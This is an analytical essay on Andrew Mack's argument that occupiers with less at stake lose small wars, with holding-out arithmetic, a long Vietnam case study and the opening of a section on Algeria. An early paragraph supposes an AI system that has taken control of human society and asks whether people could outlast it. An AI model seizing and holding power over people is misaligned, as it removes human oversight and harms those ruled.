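# Why powerful occupiers lose small wars, and whether an AI ruler could be outlasted

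## The argument that the side with more at stake outlasts the stronger side

Between 1945 and the mid-1970s, several industrial powers lost wars to much weaker opponents in territories they ruled or had sent armies to. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) opens with French Indochina, which France had held for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. The Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, and by 1954 France had nearly 200,000 troops there and conceded defeat. The United States later sent 500,000 troops to Vietnam and also withdrew them. Similar wars ended the same way in Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Morocco and Tunisia. The losing states stopped fighting even though they still had overwhelming superiority in arms and enough men and money to continue.

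Mack argued that powerful occupiers lost small wars because the wars mattered less to them than to the people they were fighting. Arreguín-Toft (2001) disputed much of this explanation in *How the Weak Win Wars*, but still treated it as the only strong general explanation anyone had offered.

The occupier is the stronger outside power that holds or fights for control of a territory. The insurgents are the armed opponents of that power, or of the local government it supports. A side's stake is what it stands to gain or lose from the outcome. Its resolve, or cost tolerance, is how much loss it will bear before it gives up. Resolve comes partly from stake, but also from discipline, hatred and confidence in victory. A side outlasts its opponent when it wins because the opponent chooses to stop while it could still continue.

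The explanation also bears on whether people could outlast a hypothetical AI ruler, meaning an AI system or group of systems that had taken control of human society and intended to keep it. If occupiers leave because they lose the will to fight before they lose the means, then people could not expect to outlast an AI ruler that never lost its will, however stubborn they were. How far to trust this inference depends on how well the explanation fits past wars.

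### From the battlefield to the occupier's politics

Mack assumes that the insurgents survive, though most earlier opponents of European armies had not. Mao Zedong, writing about the British victory over the Sudanese at Omdurman and the Italian war in Abyssinia, observed that people who fight a modern army with inferior weapons and on its own terms always lose. The Sudanese had as much at stake as the Vietnamese did later, but they still lost. To benefit from having more at stake, insurgents must first stay alive, whether they hide among a friendly population, in the anonymity of a city, or in mountains and forest. Specialists had already written a great deal about how guerrillas survive, and Mack wanted to explain why the occupier then leaves.

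Mack starts from the fact that the insurgents cannot invade the occupier's homeland. They therefore cannot defeat the occupier militarily, because a state that loses an army abroad can raise and send another. At Dien Bien Phu, the battle that decided France's war in 1954, the Vietnamese nationalists destroyed a garrison that made up, by Mack's figure, only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina. The United States was paying for most of the war, but the French government could no longer get political support for sending more troops. Mack calls this process political attrition, the wearing down of a government's political ability to continue a war.

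The occupier poses a complete threat to the insurgents because it has already invaded their country. A war in which only one side can threaten the other's survival is an asymmetric conflict. It is a total war for the insurgents but a limited one for the occupier, partly because the occupier's public would not accept full mobilisation and partly because hardly anyone in its government thinks that beating so weak an enemy will require it. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up roughly a quarter of one per cent of the American population.

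Occupation also tends to unite the occupied. Mack takes this idea from the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, who held that an outside enemy pulls a group together. He notes that repression sometimes created a common national cause where there had been little sense of one. But this happens only if the group sees the threat as aimed at all of it and thinks resistance is a real alternative to surrender. The first condition was not met in Malaya, where a deep division separated the Chinese insurgents from the Malays. In Nazi-occupied Europe, most people thought surrender was the better option until the war turned, and Communists, for whom surrender meant death, often led the resistance. This weakens the argument more than Mack acknowledges. The populations of occupied Europe had an enormous stake in the outcome, yet for years most of them did not fight. A high stake produces high resolve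 only where people also see some chance of success. Guerrilla leaders knew this and worked hard to persuade their followers that a long war would end in victory.

A nation fighting for survival puts the war ahead of everything else, but in a limited war, the occupier's supporters of the war must bargain for money, men and political time with people at home who have other priorities, such as schools. If the war is short and successful, the bargaining never becomes serious, which is why the small wars of colonial conquest aroused little opposition at home. Mack finds two exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, which were long and bitter and divided Britain.

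A long war brings higher taxes, perhaps conscription, and usually inflation. Citizens accept these burdens when they believe the country is in danger, but otherwise they begin to ask what the burdens are for, and soldiers ask why they should die. Mack thinks that moral outrage also depends largely on how much people believe is at stake. Britons protested little against the bombing of German cities, while many Americans protested against the use of napalm and defoliants in Vietnam, and he doubts that the British were more callous.

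Mack separates direct costs, the dead soldiers and wrecked equipment, from indirect costs, which are psychological and political. He holds that direct costs matter strategically only when they turn into indirect ones. The quarrel over the war then becomes an indirect cost itself, because it takes up the government's time, splits its supporters and blocks the rest of its programme. Mack rejects the idea that a nation grows steadily more tired until its leaders change their minds. Leaders who concede usually still disagree with the other side, but no longer have the political freedom to continue the war.

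The occupier's military choices make this worse. Spreading its troops out to control territory leaves each post weak and open to attack, while concentrating them leaves the rest of the country unguarded. Sending many more troops can solve this problem but increases opposition at home, and withdrawing troops to calm that opposition makes the problem worse. Insurgents can therefore gain from provoking an escalation even if they lose territory.

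### Why better generals would not have helped

Military writers had noticed that governments lost the will to continue fighting, but they tended to treat this as a misfortune from outside the army, unconnected with the kind of war it was fighting. Mack's central claim is that the loss of will follows from the structure of the conflict, meaning who can threaten whom and how much each side has to lose. Generals may make mistakes, but the conditions that produce political attrition exist before the fighting starts, and winning battles does not remove them. A victorious general may even speed up the attrition, as when the French army won in Algiers but its use of torture there helped turn opinion in France against the war.

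The best support for this argument is a comparison between two democracies. Britain under German attack suspended elections and formed a coalition government. The United States split as the war in Vietnam grew. The difference in danger can explain why Britain united and the United States divided, while party competition and a free press cannot by themselves, because both countries had them. But this is only one pair of cases, and the two wars differed in many other ways, including who started them and how they were going.

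Mack hedges most on how much the political system matters. He grants that a closed regime can hide its casualties and ban protest. But he argues that politics in any system involves conflict over resources, so under a dictatorship the dispute moves into the ruling elite, as he thought it had in Portugal over its African wars. He also grants that an occupier will be slower to withdraw if it has more than a marginal interest in the territory, or has settlers there who are fighting for their own survival. These are sensible admissions, but they are hard to reconcile with his repeated claim that opposition at home grows "inevitably". If a large enough interest can delay withdrawal indefinitely, defeat may not be inevitable even if opposition is.

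### Earlier versions of the idea

Parts of the argument predate Mack. He quotes a 1962 essay on Mao's strategy by E. L. Katzenbach, which described a war designed to be as cheap as possible for the guerrilla and as expensive as possible for the enemy. Mao reasoned that if a whole population could be brought to refuse surrender, the struggle would become a war of attrition that the population must eventually win. On Katzenbach's reading, Mao believed that countries with legislatures cannot stand a long war, financially or psychologically, and that competition between parties makes committing to one politically suicidal. This theory applies only to democracies, and Britain endured a long war despite having a legislature and several parties in 1940. Mack instead ties the enemy's weakness to how much it has at stake, which explains the British case better and also applies to occupiers that hold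 no free elections.

Henry Kissinger gave the best-known statement of this argument in an article on the Vietnam negotiations, published in January 1969, the month he became national security adviser to President Nixon. "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose", he wrote, whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win. The Americans had tried to wear down the enemy's forces while the enemy tried to exhaust the Americans psychologically. Kissinger's maxim holds only if a stalemate causes the conventional army losses that its government minds. An occupier that can hold the capital and the ports with losses it hardly notices has no reason to leave, even though it has not won.

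Steven Rosen came closest to testing this argument. His 1972 chapter "War Power and the Willingness to Suffer" treated strength and the willingness to absorb losses as separate sources of power in war. He quoted Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, as saying that the Americans would kill ten Vietnamese for every man they lost, but "it is they who will tire first". Rosen then looked at 40 international wars to see what happens when one side is stronger and the other is more willing to suffer. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, reports that the stronger side was still the favourite, by odds of 60 to 40.

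When the stronger side faced one more willing to suffer, the stronger side won more often than not, so the result does not support a rule that the side prepared to suffer more will win. Yet a 40 per cent chance for the weaker side is far better than strength alone would suggest. The sample is also small. Even if all 40 wars had been mismatches of this kind, with a split of 24 to 16, a fair coin tossed 40 times would land heads 24 or more times in about 13 of every 100 trials. Rosen's sample also covered international wars in general, while Mack's argument concerns only those in which the weaker side cannot reach the stronger side's homeland.

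Cost tolerance is hard to measure. The losses a side bore before the war ended show only the minimum it was willing to bear, because it may have won quickly or been overrun before reaching its limit.

### Holding-out time: a worked example

A little arithmetic helps to show what the argument needs. Suppose that each side goes on fighting until what it has paid equals what it had at stake. Its holding-out time, a rough measure of how long it will continue, is then

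holding-out time = stake ÷ cost per year.

If each side fights until its losses equal its stake, an occupier with a stake of 12 and losses of 2 a year holds out for 6 years, while insurgents with a stake of 200 and losses of 10 a year hold out for 20. The occupier leaves first, so the insurgents win despite having lost five times as much, 60 to the occupier's 12. But if the occupier could raise the insurgents' losses to 40 a year, they would quit after 5 years, one year before the occupier would have, even though their stake is still 200.

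| Case | Occupier's stake and yearly cost | Occupier holds out | Insurgents' stake and yearly cost | Insurgents hold out | Who quits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 and 2 | 6 years | 200 and 10 | 20 years | Occupier |
| Insurgents' cost rises | 12 and 2 | 6 years | 200 and 40 | 5 years | Insurgents |
| Same, but the occupier's own cost doubles | 12 and 4 | 3 years | 200 and 40 | 5 years | Occupier |
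| Cheap occupation | 12 and 0.5 | 24 years | 200 and 10 | 20 years | Insurgents |

So the insurgents outlast the occupier only if their stake exceeds the occupier's by a larger factor than their yearly losses do. In the starting case, they have nearly 17 times as much at stake and lose 5 times as much a year, so they outlast the occupier. If they lose 20 times as much a year, the occupier outlasts them. The break-even point is a yearly loss of about 33 for the insurgents.

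Military strength still matters in this argument, since a stronger army can usually hurt its enemy more than its enemy can hurt it. In a comment printed with Mueller's article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the gap in power made the Communists in Vietnam suffer far more than the Americans, and that the gap in stakes had to outweigh this difference.

The third row is closer to Mack's view of escalation. An occupier can rarely hurt the insurgents four times as much without increasing its own losses, and if those losses double, it withdraws after 3 years instead of 6.

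The last row bears on the puzzle about France. The army of 1954 had about thirteen times as many troops as the colonial garrison. If costs rose in proportion, a France that could have paid for the garrison for a century (an invented figure) could have paid for the larger army for only seven or eight years. France may therefore have cared as much about Indochina in 1954 as in 1900, but faced a much larger bill.

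### What the example leaves out

The formula treats a stake as a budget that losses use up, but a careful decision-maker would ignore lives and money already lost because they cannot be recovered. Economists call these sunk costs. Each year, the decision-maker would consider only whether the chance of winning from here is worth another year's losses. An occupier that has already lost 10 should go on if one more year, with losses of 2, gives it an even chance of securing something worth 12. An occupier that has lost nothing should leave at once if it has no chance of winning. Governments also make the opposite mistake and fight on because they have already lost so much. Mack's mechanism does not depend on either kind of reasoning. In his account, past losses matter because they have created opponents at home, who are still there the next year.

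The argument also leaves out what each side believes. If both sides knew all the numbers in the starting case, there would be no war, because the occupier would see that it would lose 12 and gain nothing. Such wars begin because somebody is wrong or unsure. Occupiers typically start out confident of a quick victory, and each side has reason to exaggerate how long it can last. Betts thought that in Vietnam each side's tolerance of losses rose and fell with how close it believed it was to success. A 1972 study by Barringer provides some wider evidence that beliefs matter. In that study, the best single marker of a settlement was that the outcome had become apparent to both sides. Rummel cited it in a 1979 review of research on how wars end, *Propositions And Evidence On The Causes And Conditions Of Ending International Conflict*. He declined to rest a conclusion on one study, which seems right.

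In game theory, the extreme case is an obstinate player, one who never concedes, whatever its losses. An opponent who becomes certain of facing such a player has no reason to keep taking losses in the hope that it will give in. The opponent can only destroy the player's ability to fight or stop fighting.

The example also treats each side as a single actor, but real sides contain factions. Settlers, arms manufacturers or a general staff may have far more to lose than the country as a whole, and how long an occupier holds out depends on who is in power and whom they answer to. The stakes can also change. A harsh occupation can raise the insurgents' stake, and a government raises its own when it ties its prestige to victory.

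Finally, the outcome depends on what the occupier wants. An occupier that wants land has a brute-force aim, because it can seize and hold the land without anyone's cooperation. If it wants the other side to stop doing something, its aim is coercive and succeeds only when the other side changes its behaviour, which a stubborn enemy can refuse to do for as long as it exists.

### What would count against the argument

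The argument cannot be refuted if the stakes are inferred from the outcome, so that an occupier is said to have had little at stake if it left and a lot if it stayed. Mack comes close to this when he cites Soviet security interests to explain why the Soviet Union kept its hold on Hungary and Czechoslovakia, though he reasonably adds that the Soviet army crushed the resistance too fast for attrition to begin. A fair test has to judge the stakes from evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as what leaders said and budgeted for before the war, whether the territory lay on their border, and whether losing it would expose them to attack.

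With the stakes fixed in that way, an occupier that had a small stake but stayed through decades of real losses would be evidence against Mack's argument. So would an occupier that left without a serious quarrel at home, and Mack himself describes a possible example, the Dutch withdrawal from Indonesia. He concludes that internal dissent forced the outside power out in every asymmetric conflict where it had to withdraw, but a few pages earlier he calls an American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid the critical factor in the Dutch case. The Dutch may have quarrelled over the threat, but it came from an ally with its own purposes, and Mack admits that he can say nothing general about that kind of pressure.

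Whether costs lead to withdrawal can also be tested. Rummel found that the evidence, though mixed, leaned towards no relation between how bloody a war is and how long it lasts. This is weaker evidence than it seems against theories in which costs drive one side out, because countries may accept heavier losses in wars that matter more to them. A stake of 120 with a yearly cost of 20 gives the same 6 years as a stake of 12 with a yearly cost of 2. Mack had already criticized such studies, including Rummel's earlier work, for combining wars of survival with wars of choice, in which he expected opposite effects. Strong evidence against Mack would have to come from asymmetric conflicts alone and show that occupiers with mounting losses and low stakes were no more likely to leave than others.

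Mack's claim about generalship is easier to challenge. If the structure of the conflict decides who wins, occupiers in the same structural position should fare about equally well however they fight. The weaker side's share of victories also should not rise over time while the gap in power stays the same, but Arreguín-Toft finds that it has risen since 1800. If the occupier's choice of strategy separated the winners from the losers in a set of wars with similar stakes and similar gaps in power, Mack's account would still explain why opposition grows at home, but not who wins.

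## The United States in Vietnam, 1965–1975

The Vietnam War is the best fit for Mack's argument. Arreguín-Toft therefore chose it to test his rival explanation, reasoning that if his explanation did better even here, it was probably the better theory. In 1954 a conference in Geneva had divided Vietnam between a communist North under Ho Chi Minh and an anti-communist South that the United States supported. By early 1965 the South was losing to the Viet Cong (southern communist guerrillas) and the northern troops fighting beside them. In March President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against the North and sent the first American combat troops to the South. The United States had about 23,000 military personnel there at the end of 1964 and more than 500,000 in 1968.

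Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying each side's population by its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total, because a great power has commitments elsewhere. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in uniform, against 19 million people and 256,000 troops in North Vietnam. The ratio is roughly 50 to 1, or about 53 to 1 including the allies that sent combat troops.

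Johnson wanted a South Vietnam that could survive without communist rule. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1966 that the United States did not seek to overthrow the government of the North, only to end its campaign against the South. This was a coercive aim, because American troops could hold the South's cities for as long as they stayed but could leave with the aim achieved only if the North's leaders gave up.

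### The search for a breaking point

American officials assumed that these leaders would give up once the war had hurt them enough. Mueller describes several ways officials hoped this would happen. The communists might fade away, as guerrillas had in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. They might settle for the old border, as the communist side had in Korea in 1953. Or the Soviet Union might tire of the expense and press its ally to stop. In late 1965 McNamara estimated a 50 percent chance of success by early 1967. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, was still confident in 1967: "We'll just go on bleeding them until Hanoi wakes up".

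Mueller asked whether this plan had been unreasonable from the start. He began with the Defense Department's figures for battle deaths from 1965 to 1974, which were 46,498 Americans, 220,357 South Vietnamese and 950,765 communists. Including accidents and illness, about 58,000 Americans died in the war. The communist figure rested partly on the "body count", a tally of enemy dead that officers had good reason to inflate. When a former officer surveyed Army generals who had commanded in the war, 61 per cent of those who replied said the count was often inflated, and 26 per cent said it was accurate within reason. Defense Department analysts who studied captured documents thought the count was at least 30 per cent too high. But the communists also hid their dead, and nobody could count everyone killed by bombs and artillery. In 1969 the northern commander, General Giap, agreed with an interviewer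 that he had lost half a million men.

Mueller settled on a rough estimate of 500,000 to 600,000. According to *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, the American troop and casualty figures are relatively accurate but most of the other statistics are problematic.

Mueller then estimated what share of the communist population had died. A 1960 census had counted 15.9 million people in the North, and about 14 million lived in the South. He assumed that some 4 million southerners belonged politically with the North, which gave a communist "population" of 20 million and losses of 2.5 to 3 per cent. He compared this with losses in a list of 100 international wars since 1816 by the political scientists J. David Singer and Melvin Small. Very few of the hundreds of participants in those wars had lost as much as 2 per cent.

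| Country and war | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War (1932–35) | 5.6% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% each |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese communists, 1965–74 | 2.5–3% |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| China and North Korea combined, Korean War | under 0.2% |

Mueller concluded that the Americans had made a reasonable mistake. Most of the countries that lost more than 2 per cent of their population were fighting for their existence in the world wars. But North Vietnam's leaders could have withdrawn behind their border and tried again later, as almost any other government would have done. He found no convincing sign that they ever came close to breaking. He thought their limit might have been 4 or 5 per cent, or near extermination.

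The estimate depends on a population of 20 million. Using the whole population of both halves of Vietnam lowers the losses to between 1.7 and 2 per cent, and using only the North's raises them to between 3.1 and 3.8 per cent. Even the lowest figure is above Japan's. A more serious difficulty is that the communists spread their losses over ten years. They lost at most 0.3 per cent of their 20 million people a year, while Germany lost about 0.7 per cent a year in the Second World War. Children were also growing up to replace the dead. Defense Department analysts had concluded that the United States could not exhaust the North's supply of young men, so attrition could succeed only by changing the minds of the North's leaders.

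American battle deaths came to about 0.024 per cent of the US population, less than a hundredth of the share the communists lost. If how long each side held out depended only on its stakes and losses, the communists would have needed more than a hundred times as much at stake per person to outlast the Americans. Stakes alone probably do not explain so large a gap. Mueller put much weight on organisation and morale, drawing on interviews with prisoners by Konrad Kellen of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kellen found a firm belief that the communists could not lose, a deep hatred of the Americans, and group self-criticism sessions that helped soldiers overcome the fear of death.

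### From Tet to the fall of Saigon

In November 1967 Westmoreland announced that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt". At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities and towns throughout South Vietnam. They hoped to bring down the government and start a general uprising, but did neither, and about 30,000 of them were killed. According to American Heritage's *The Meaning of Tet*, the offensive left the Viet Cong without an effective army, and they had to rebuild from scratch.

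Polls taken immediately after the attacks showed that Americans at first became more supportive of escalation, as Hampson (2004) recalled in *After Tet Polls also Showed Americans Wanted to Send More Troops*. But the offensive had shown that an enemy supposedly near defeat could attack everywhere, and political attrition now began to limit what the government could do. The generals asked for about 200,000 more men, and Johnson refused. Mack notes that this was the first such refusal, although the military situation had worsened. In March Senator Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, won 42 per cent of the vote against Johnson in the Democratic primary in New Hampshire. On 31 March Johnson cut back the bombing and announced that he would not run for re-election.

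Later that year Johnson stopped bombing the North altogether. Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, gradually handed the ground war to the South Vietnamese army, a policy known as Vietnamization. By the end of 1972 only about 24,000 American troops remained.

The army had also become harder to keep in the field. The government drafted nearly 300,000 men in 1968 but only about 50,000 in 1972, and it ended the draft in 1973. Between 1966 and 1971 the Army's desertion rate rose about fivefold, and some units in Vietnam refused orders to fight. Mack had expected soldiers in a limited war to start asking why they should die. In Vietnam, though, the withdrawal was part of the reason they asked, since few wanted to be the last to die in a war their government was leaving.

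In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with 14 divisions and 200 tanks. Nixon resumed bombing the North and mined its main harbour. South Vietnamese troops, with American air support, defeated the offensive but could not drive the northern units out completely. That autumn the Democratic candidate for president, George McGovern, campaigned on the 20,000 Americans who had died in the war under Nixon. As Salon (2014) recounts, the death toll did not sway voters, and Nixon won 49 of the 50 states. Nixon had already brought most of the troops home, and the two candidates differed on much else, so the result does not show that voters had come to accept the war.

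Nixon bombed Hanoi heavily in December 1972, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in Paris the following month. The Americans agreed to leave, while the northern divisions stayed in the South. Nixon secretly assured the South's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would retaliate if the North broke the agreement, but in 1973 Congress banned American military operations in Indochina. In 1974 Congress cut military aid to the South to $700 million, well below the administration's request. The southern army, which the Americans had built to rely on heavy firepower, began to run short of ammunition and spare parts. When the North attacked again in 1975, Thieu ordered a retreat to a shorter line. The retreat became a rout, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

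The later part of this history does not fit the simple calculation of holding-out time. American deaths fell from nearly 17,000 in 1968 to fewer than 1,000 in 1972, and to almost none after the agreement. If only yearly losses had mattered, the United States could have gone on supplying ammunition and air support for decades. Mack's version fits better, because in it past losses can create opponents who remain after the losses stop. But the Watergate scandal, which forced Nixon to resign in August 1974, also weakened the presidency. Without it, Congress might have been slower to cut off support for the South.

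### Casualties or fading hope

Throughout the war the Gallup polling organisation asked Americans whether sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake. The share who said yes rose from 24 per cent in August 1965 to 47 per cent in October 1967 and 61 per cent in May 1971. Scholars disagree about why support fell.

In his 1973 book *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, Mueller attributed the fall in public support to casualties. He found that in both Korea and Vietnam, support dropped by about 15 percentage points each time the total number of Americans killed, wounded or missing rose tenfold. A rise from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore reduced support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Under this formula, early casualties reduce support the most, and an occupier that keeps fighting loses support more slowly as casualties mount.

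After interviewing senior officials from the Johnson administration, Lorell and Kelley concluded in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (1985) that support for a limited war falls as casualties mount, whatever interests are at stake. If they are right, that is a problem for the argument from stakes, according to which the public should tolerate more losses in a war that matters more.

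In a critical blog post, *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, Miller (2007) pointed to the Second World War. Early in 1944, despite heavy losses, only 14 per cent of Americans thought they would come to see entering the war as a mistake. This comparison cannot show what kept support high, because most Americans in 1944 believed both that the war was necessary and that they would win it.

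Miller also noticed a statistical weakness in Mueller's result. Total casualties can only rise, so they will correlate with anything else that changes steadily during a long war. Mueller found no significant link between opposition to the war and personal exposure to the draft, which suggests that opponents were not mainly people afraid for themselves or their families.

The main rival view is that people tolerate casualties while they expect to win. In *Success Matters*, Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) argued that tolerance depends partly on whether people think a war is right, but more on whether they think it will succeed. They reanalysed older polls, but their own surveys were about Iraq. Their later book, *Paying the Human Costs of War*, makes the stronger claim that people will support a mission with many casualties if they expect it to succeed, and will abandon one with few if they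 expect it to fail.

Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, tested the two views on the wars Mueller had studied. Pollsters had asked the "mistake" question in only about a third of the months of the Vietnam War, so they added answers to similar questions and used a statistical method that can handle the remaining gaps. They also accounted for the tendency of each month's opinion to resemble the previous month's.

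For Korea, the effect of casualties on support for the war disappeared once the analysis accounted for China's entry, which cut support by about 22 points. For Vietnam, a simple analysis showed support falling by nearly 10 points for each tenfold rise in American deaths. Accounting for Tet and Nixon's election reduced this to fewer than 4 points and left only weak evidence of any effect. The estimates imply that Tet lowered support by about 14 points in the long run, if the usual reading of such a model is right. In the few surveys that asked about the prospect of victory, people who expected to win supported the war more, whichever party they belonged to.

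This is good evidence that casualties were not the only reason Americans turned against the war, but it is not conclusive. More than half of the rise in the share of Americans calling the war a mistake came before Tet, and either casualties or a slow loss of confidence could explain that earlier rise. It is also hard to tell from surveys which belief came first, since people who already dislike a war may tell pollsters that it cannot be won.

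If casualties turn the public against a war, insurgents who hope to outlast an occupier must keep inflicting them, but if the public turns because it loses hope of victory, insurgents can gain simply by surviving and showing that the end is not near. In both cases, a public with little at stake will accept few losses even when victory looks likely, and fewer still when it does not.

### How unequal the stakes were

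American leaders considered the war important. In 1965 the reporter David Halberstam, later a well-known critic of the war, called Vietnam perhaps one of only five or six countries "truly vital to U.S. interests". Almost everyone in the administration agreed, and Under Secretary of State George Ball was the main dissenter. Arreguín-Toft takes this as evidence against Mack, because a powerful state can come to believe that its standing in the world depends on a distant war, which makes its power a poor guide to its resolve. He adds that South Vietnam's fate seemed important to Johnson, who kept the war limited because he feared Chinese intervention and a third world war.

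These objections weaken Mack's claim that a gap in power produces a gap in stakes, but they do less to weaken the claim that the stakes were unequal. Johnson may have cared about South Vietnam, but his fear of war with China shows that he cared more about avoiding that war. Betts, in his comment on Mueller's article, argued that only the defence of Europe could have led the United States to make an unlimited commitment. Johnson called Vietnam vital but did not mobilise the country to fight for it, which also suggests that the American stake was limited.

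The American stake may also have shrunk during the war. In his reply to Betts, Mueller noted that the Indonesian army began to destroy the country's large communist party late in 1965, and that China soon turned inward during the Cultural Revolution. A communist victory in Vietnam then seemed less likely to spread. If he is right, winning became less valuable to the Americans while the war grew more expensive. That would support the argument from stakes, but not Mack's view that the structure of the conflict fixes the stakes in advance.

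North Vietnam's stake is harder to judge. Mueller thought that unification was "far from central" to the state's survival. Betts replied that unification may have been close to an absolute goal, because northern leaders saw the South as part of their own country. Frederick Brown, a State Department official who also commented on the article, called unification the North's national purpose. Mueller accepted in his reply that the losses the communists were willing to bear showed how much they valued it. But this reasoning is circular if the stake is then used to explain why they bore the losses.

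Some evidence about the North's stake in the war does not depend on how the war went. The northern leaders accepted the division of the country in 1954, so they were willing to wait for unification, but they never gave it up. They were fighting over who would govern Vietnam, which mattered more to them than to the Americans. Their stake was high, but the survival of the northern state was not directly at risk. "Total war for survival" describes the Viet Cong's position better, but the Tet Offensive had shattered their forces by the middle of 1968, and northern regular troops did most of the fighting after that.

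Arreguín-Toft attributes the North's resolve to nationalism and to anger at the bombing. If he is right, the United States bombed the North to break its resolve but strengthened it instead.

### Four kinds of fighting

Arreguín-Toft argues that the stronger side loses when it uses the wrong strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. He expects the stronger side to win when both sides use the same approach, because nothing then offsets its greater strength. When the approaches differ, he expects the war to drag on and the weaker side to win. He divides the American war into four kinds of fighting, most of which went on at the same time.

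| Kind of fighting | American approach | Communist approach | Who won, according to Arreguín-Toft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct: fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Communists |
| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy operations against guerrillas, 1965–73 | Direct | Indirect | Communists |
| Forced resettlement and the Phoenix programme, 1965–73 | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

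The bombing failed to change the northern leaders' aims. American firepower destroyed communist units so reliably in large battles that the communists learned to avoid them and put more effort into guerrilla war. American troops then searched for guerrillas with tactics designed for a regular army. Their heavy use of artillery and air strikes killed many civilians and drove others towards the Viet Cong.

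Marines in the far north of South Vietnam instead placed small units in villages to fight alongside local men, then gradually extended the area they protected. This worked militarily, but it was slow, and it showed that the South Vietnamese government could not protect its own people.

The fourth row is the least convincing. It combines the Phoenix programme, which killed or captured Viet Cong leaders, with the "strategic hamlets", fortified villages where the government forcibly moved peasants. Arreguín-Toft considers the hamlets a failure, and they were used mainly in 1962 and 1963, before American combat troops arrived. He also suggests that Phoenix may have provoked the Tet offensive, but the communists were already planning Tet when Phoenix was just beginning.

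A larger problem is that, by his count, each side won two of the four contests, so the table can explain the result only if some kinds of fighting mattered more than others. He judges that the search-and-destroy operations decided the war, but that is easier to conclude when you already know that the United States lost.

He also says that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but that the United States left because the public had turned against the war. On this account, strategy explains why the war lasted long enough for opposition to grow, and Mack's argument explains why that opposition could force a withdrawal. Combining the two explanations this way seems reasonable, but it contradicts Mack's claim that generalship made little difference, because a strategy that produced a quick victory would have left little time for opposition to develop.

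### Whether the war was nearly won

Several people who took part in the war or advised on it believed the United States stopped just short of victory. Sir Robert Thompson, a British expert on fighting guerrillas, said that after eleven days of bombing in December 1972, "you had won the war". Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought the raids had finally changed the northern leaders' minds. Their evidence was that the North had used up its anti-aircraft missiles around Hanoi and that mines had closed its main harbour. Sharp also cited an American prisoner who had seen his guards turn pale.

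Mueller was not persuaded. The North had recovered from every earlier escalation, and supplies could still arrive by rail from China. In May 1972 American aircraft destroyed an important bridge at Thanh Hoa after years of trying, but the North Vietnamese had it working again by July.

In *A Better War*, the historian Lewis Sorley argues more broadly that General Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968, fought far more effectively by concentrating on protecting the population. This argument has some merit. Betts, who did not think the war was close to being won, wrote that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that the Americans and the Saigon government had won the guerrilla war by 1973. But Arreguín-Toft points out that Tet had already crippled the Viet Cong and that the North had pulled back to recover, so almost any strategy would have looked successful in those years. Meanwhile,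 the North was saving its strength until the Americans had left.

Nobody can know whether American air power and money could have kept the South going for another ten years. If they could have, the United States gave up when holding on had come to require fairly little, probably because of political exhaustion at home. Betts said that Hanoi never broke "because it preferred endless war to defeat", while the American public preferred defeat to endless war. This is close to Mack's view, but describing what each side chose does not by itself show that the stakes were the reason.

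### The conventional ending

A regular army with tanks and artillery, not a guerrilla force, took Saigon two years after the last American troops had left. The argument from stakes can explain why the Americans went home, but it is much less useful for explaining why the South then collapsed. Betts thought the governments in Hanoi and Saigon had comparable stakes in the war.

Mueller assumed that 4 million southerners sided with the communists, which leaves 10 million who did not. South Vietnam's 220,357 battle deaths were 2.2 per cent of those 10 million, an extraordinary sacrifice by Mueller's own standard and not far below the communists' 2.5 to 3 per cent. The South still lost, because its government was corrupt and badly led, and without American supplies its army could not fight the way it had been trained to.

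The North also depended on outside help, but the Soviet Union and China kept supplying it. The Americans never invaded its territory, so it could train new troops there and wait. Even an invasion might not have defeated it. Mueller thought the United States could then have faced a long guerrilla war across all of Indochina, much like the one the French had lost. North Vietnam outlasted the Americans and then had to defeat the South Vietnamese army, which took a 14-division offensive in 1972 and another offensive in 1975.

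## Colonial wars with settlers: Algeria, Portuguese Africa and Rhodesia

In Algeria, Portugal's African colonies and Rhodesia, part of the ruling side lived in the territory. If the insurgents won, these settlers would lose their political power, probably much of their property and perhaps their safety, whereas few Americans lost their homes when the United States left Vietnam. Mack thought settlers would hold back any government that wanted to leave and, if it decided to leave anyway, would try to break away and fight on alone. If they broke away, both sides would be fighting for survival, and the war would no longer be asymmetric.

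Movements that fought settler or colonial rule went on to govern all of these countries, so the ruling side did not win any of the wars, even when survival was at stake. But the cases differ a good deal in how long the ruling side lasted and what finally stopped it.

### Algeria, 1954–1962

France invaded Algeria in 1830 and from 1848 treated it legally as part of France. By the 1950s about a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954 with a few hundred fighters. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France, who had just taken France out of Indochina, told the National Assembly that the Algerian departments were "irrevocably French". His interior minister, François Mitterrand, said that "the only negotiation is war". Both men spoke before France had lost or spent much in the war, so their words are fair evidence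 that France valued Algeria more than Indochina.

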